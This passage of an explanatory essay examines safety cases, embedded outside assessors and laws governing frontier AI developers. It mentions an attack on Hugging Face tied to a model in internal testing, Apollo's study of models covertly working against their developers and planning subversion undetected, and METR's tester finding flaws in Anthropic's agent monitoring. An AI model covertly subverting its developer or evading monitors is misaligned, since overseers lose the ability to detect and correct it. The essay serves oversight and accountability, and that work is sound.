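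The methods for supporting such arguments are still immature. *Safety Cases*, written by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that safety cases can help developers demonstrate safety to decision-makers, but it also lists open research questions about the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan still described the debate as "nascent" in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (March 2026).

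OpenAI is similarly cautious about what it can deliver. Its guidelines of 28 September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, propose that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before.

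By OpenAI's account, its documents are not yet full safety cases. Their timing is still an improvement, because a case written just before public release would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which happened while the models were in internal testing.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. The company isolates models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during staff use, and adds protection against large-scale misuse at release. It also says a central system can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An assessor could time this, but it would be much harder to check whether the monitoring would detect a reason to give the order.

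Anthropic and Google DeepMind also publish safety frameworks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes both as providing for outside evaluation "as appropriate", which leaves the developer to decide when it is appropriate. Anthropic still let an outsider test its monitoring in March 2026, when one employee of METR, the organisation that later investigated the Hugging Face attack, spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that outsiders can find reasons for doubt that a developer has missed, but a three-week test of part of one system by one person gives little indication of how many remain.

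### Approval by the company's leaders

OpenAI's leaders accept the risk. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* adds a written record. When OpenAI judges the remaining risk acceptable, it documents why, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. This record could work like a good defeater card, which also lists the events that should reopen a doubt. The framework defines severe harm to include incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage, but its rules for accepting risk set no maximum probability for such an incident. The leaders make what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment",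 so an outsider could check whether they had considered the evidence but not whether they had met a fixed standard.

Internal approval is faster and draws on closer knowledge of the system. These advantages matter more while the model is still in training and few outsiders know what it can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it and making clear who is accountable for decisions based on the results. That should reduce confirmation bias among the assessors, but the company's leaders still answer for its revenue as well as its safety. A military duty holder is in a similar position, as a member of the organisation that wants the equipment.

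### Assessors inside the company

An embedded assessor works inside the developer's organisation, usually in its offices, with access to its systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues compare this with the inspection of banks, nuclear plants and meat producers. Someone who tests a model only from outside cannot see whether the company's monitors cover its own agents or whether anyone responds to an alarm.

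The research organisations METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August 2026 to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They could not question the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly. They also had so much material to analyse that they had to give a substantial part of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Afterwards Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, committed to hosting embedded assessors.

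In September OpenAI set out four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
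| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, without payment |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the work that comes closest to testing an assurance argument. Apollo will examine four claims, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026): training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not elicit it, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last claim deserves the most scrutiny, because if a model could plan subversion undetected, finding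 no subversion in tests or internal use would prove little.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce's staff can read OpenAI's safety case documentation and the raw reasoning of several models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI can also request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will get the full report, and Transluce can take disputes to that committee.

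Under these terms, the public will learn least about the models that no outsider has tested. However, Transluce can disclose which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers of the report will at least know where evidence is missing.

Critics say the pilot falls short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access", and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees,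 that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The restriction on conversations is probably the most damaging. Some of Boeing's engineers had asked the right questions about MCAS, but their concerns did not reach the FAA. An assessor who can speak only to approved employees may never meet an engineer with similar concerns. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

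The four differ in how independent they are of OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, because OpenAI's own researchers are the main readers of what it produces. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Transluce takes no payment, but it relies on OpenAI for computing power and workspace, and OpenAI must approve its staff.

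Charnock and colleagues want a stronger arrangement, with continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months and the same access as employees doing similar work. Serious concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and to a government body if that failed. The assessors would still not approve anything. OpenAI describes outside assessments as additional evidence that helps inform its deployment decisions, so its leaders can release a model despite an unfavourable report.

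### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It does not require a safety case, and a developer needs no permission to release a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its framework under this law and its public summary of the safety framework that the EU's code of practice calls for.

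The EU code, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, comes closer to requiring a safety case. Signatories have to give the European Commission's AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable, so they must supply an argument as well as test results. They also generally have to involve qualified independent evaluators. But the developer decides whether to release the model. The Commission can demand more information or act against a model afterwards, so its role is closer to that of America's road safety agency than to that of a European type-approval authority.

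According to Charnock and colleagues, Illinois's SB 315 makes large developers hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with its requirements, which include publishing a safety framework. Such an audit could reveal that a company had ignored its own rules, but it might not reveal that the rules were too weak, which is the problem Buhl and colleagues wanted safety cases to expose. California's SB 813 may eventually supply more assessors, but developers will not have to use them.

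OpenAI has asked governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before release, and on 30 November its *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared standards. A company that helps write the standards may favour ones it already meets, though it knows more than most governments about what is practical.

Neither SB 53 nor the EU code currently requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, even one that might help someone hack a fleet of driverless vehicles. By contrast, a company will need a minister's authorisation before even one of its vans can drive itself on a British road. Requiring approval for AI models would not be enough if the regulator could not judge the safety case. Buhl and colleagues suggest an intermediate step, in which developers must submit their safety cases but the regulator cannot yet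 block a release. Its staff could then practise on real cases and compare their doubts with what happened after each release, before anyone had to rely on their approval.
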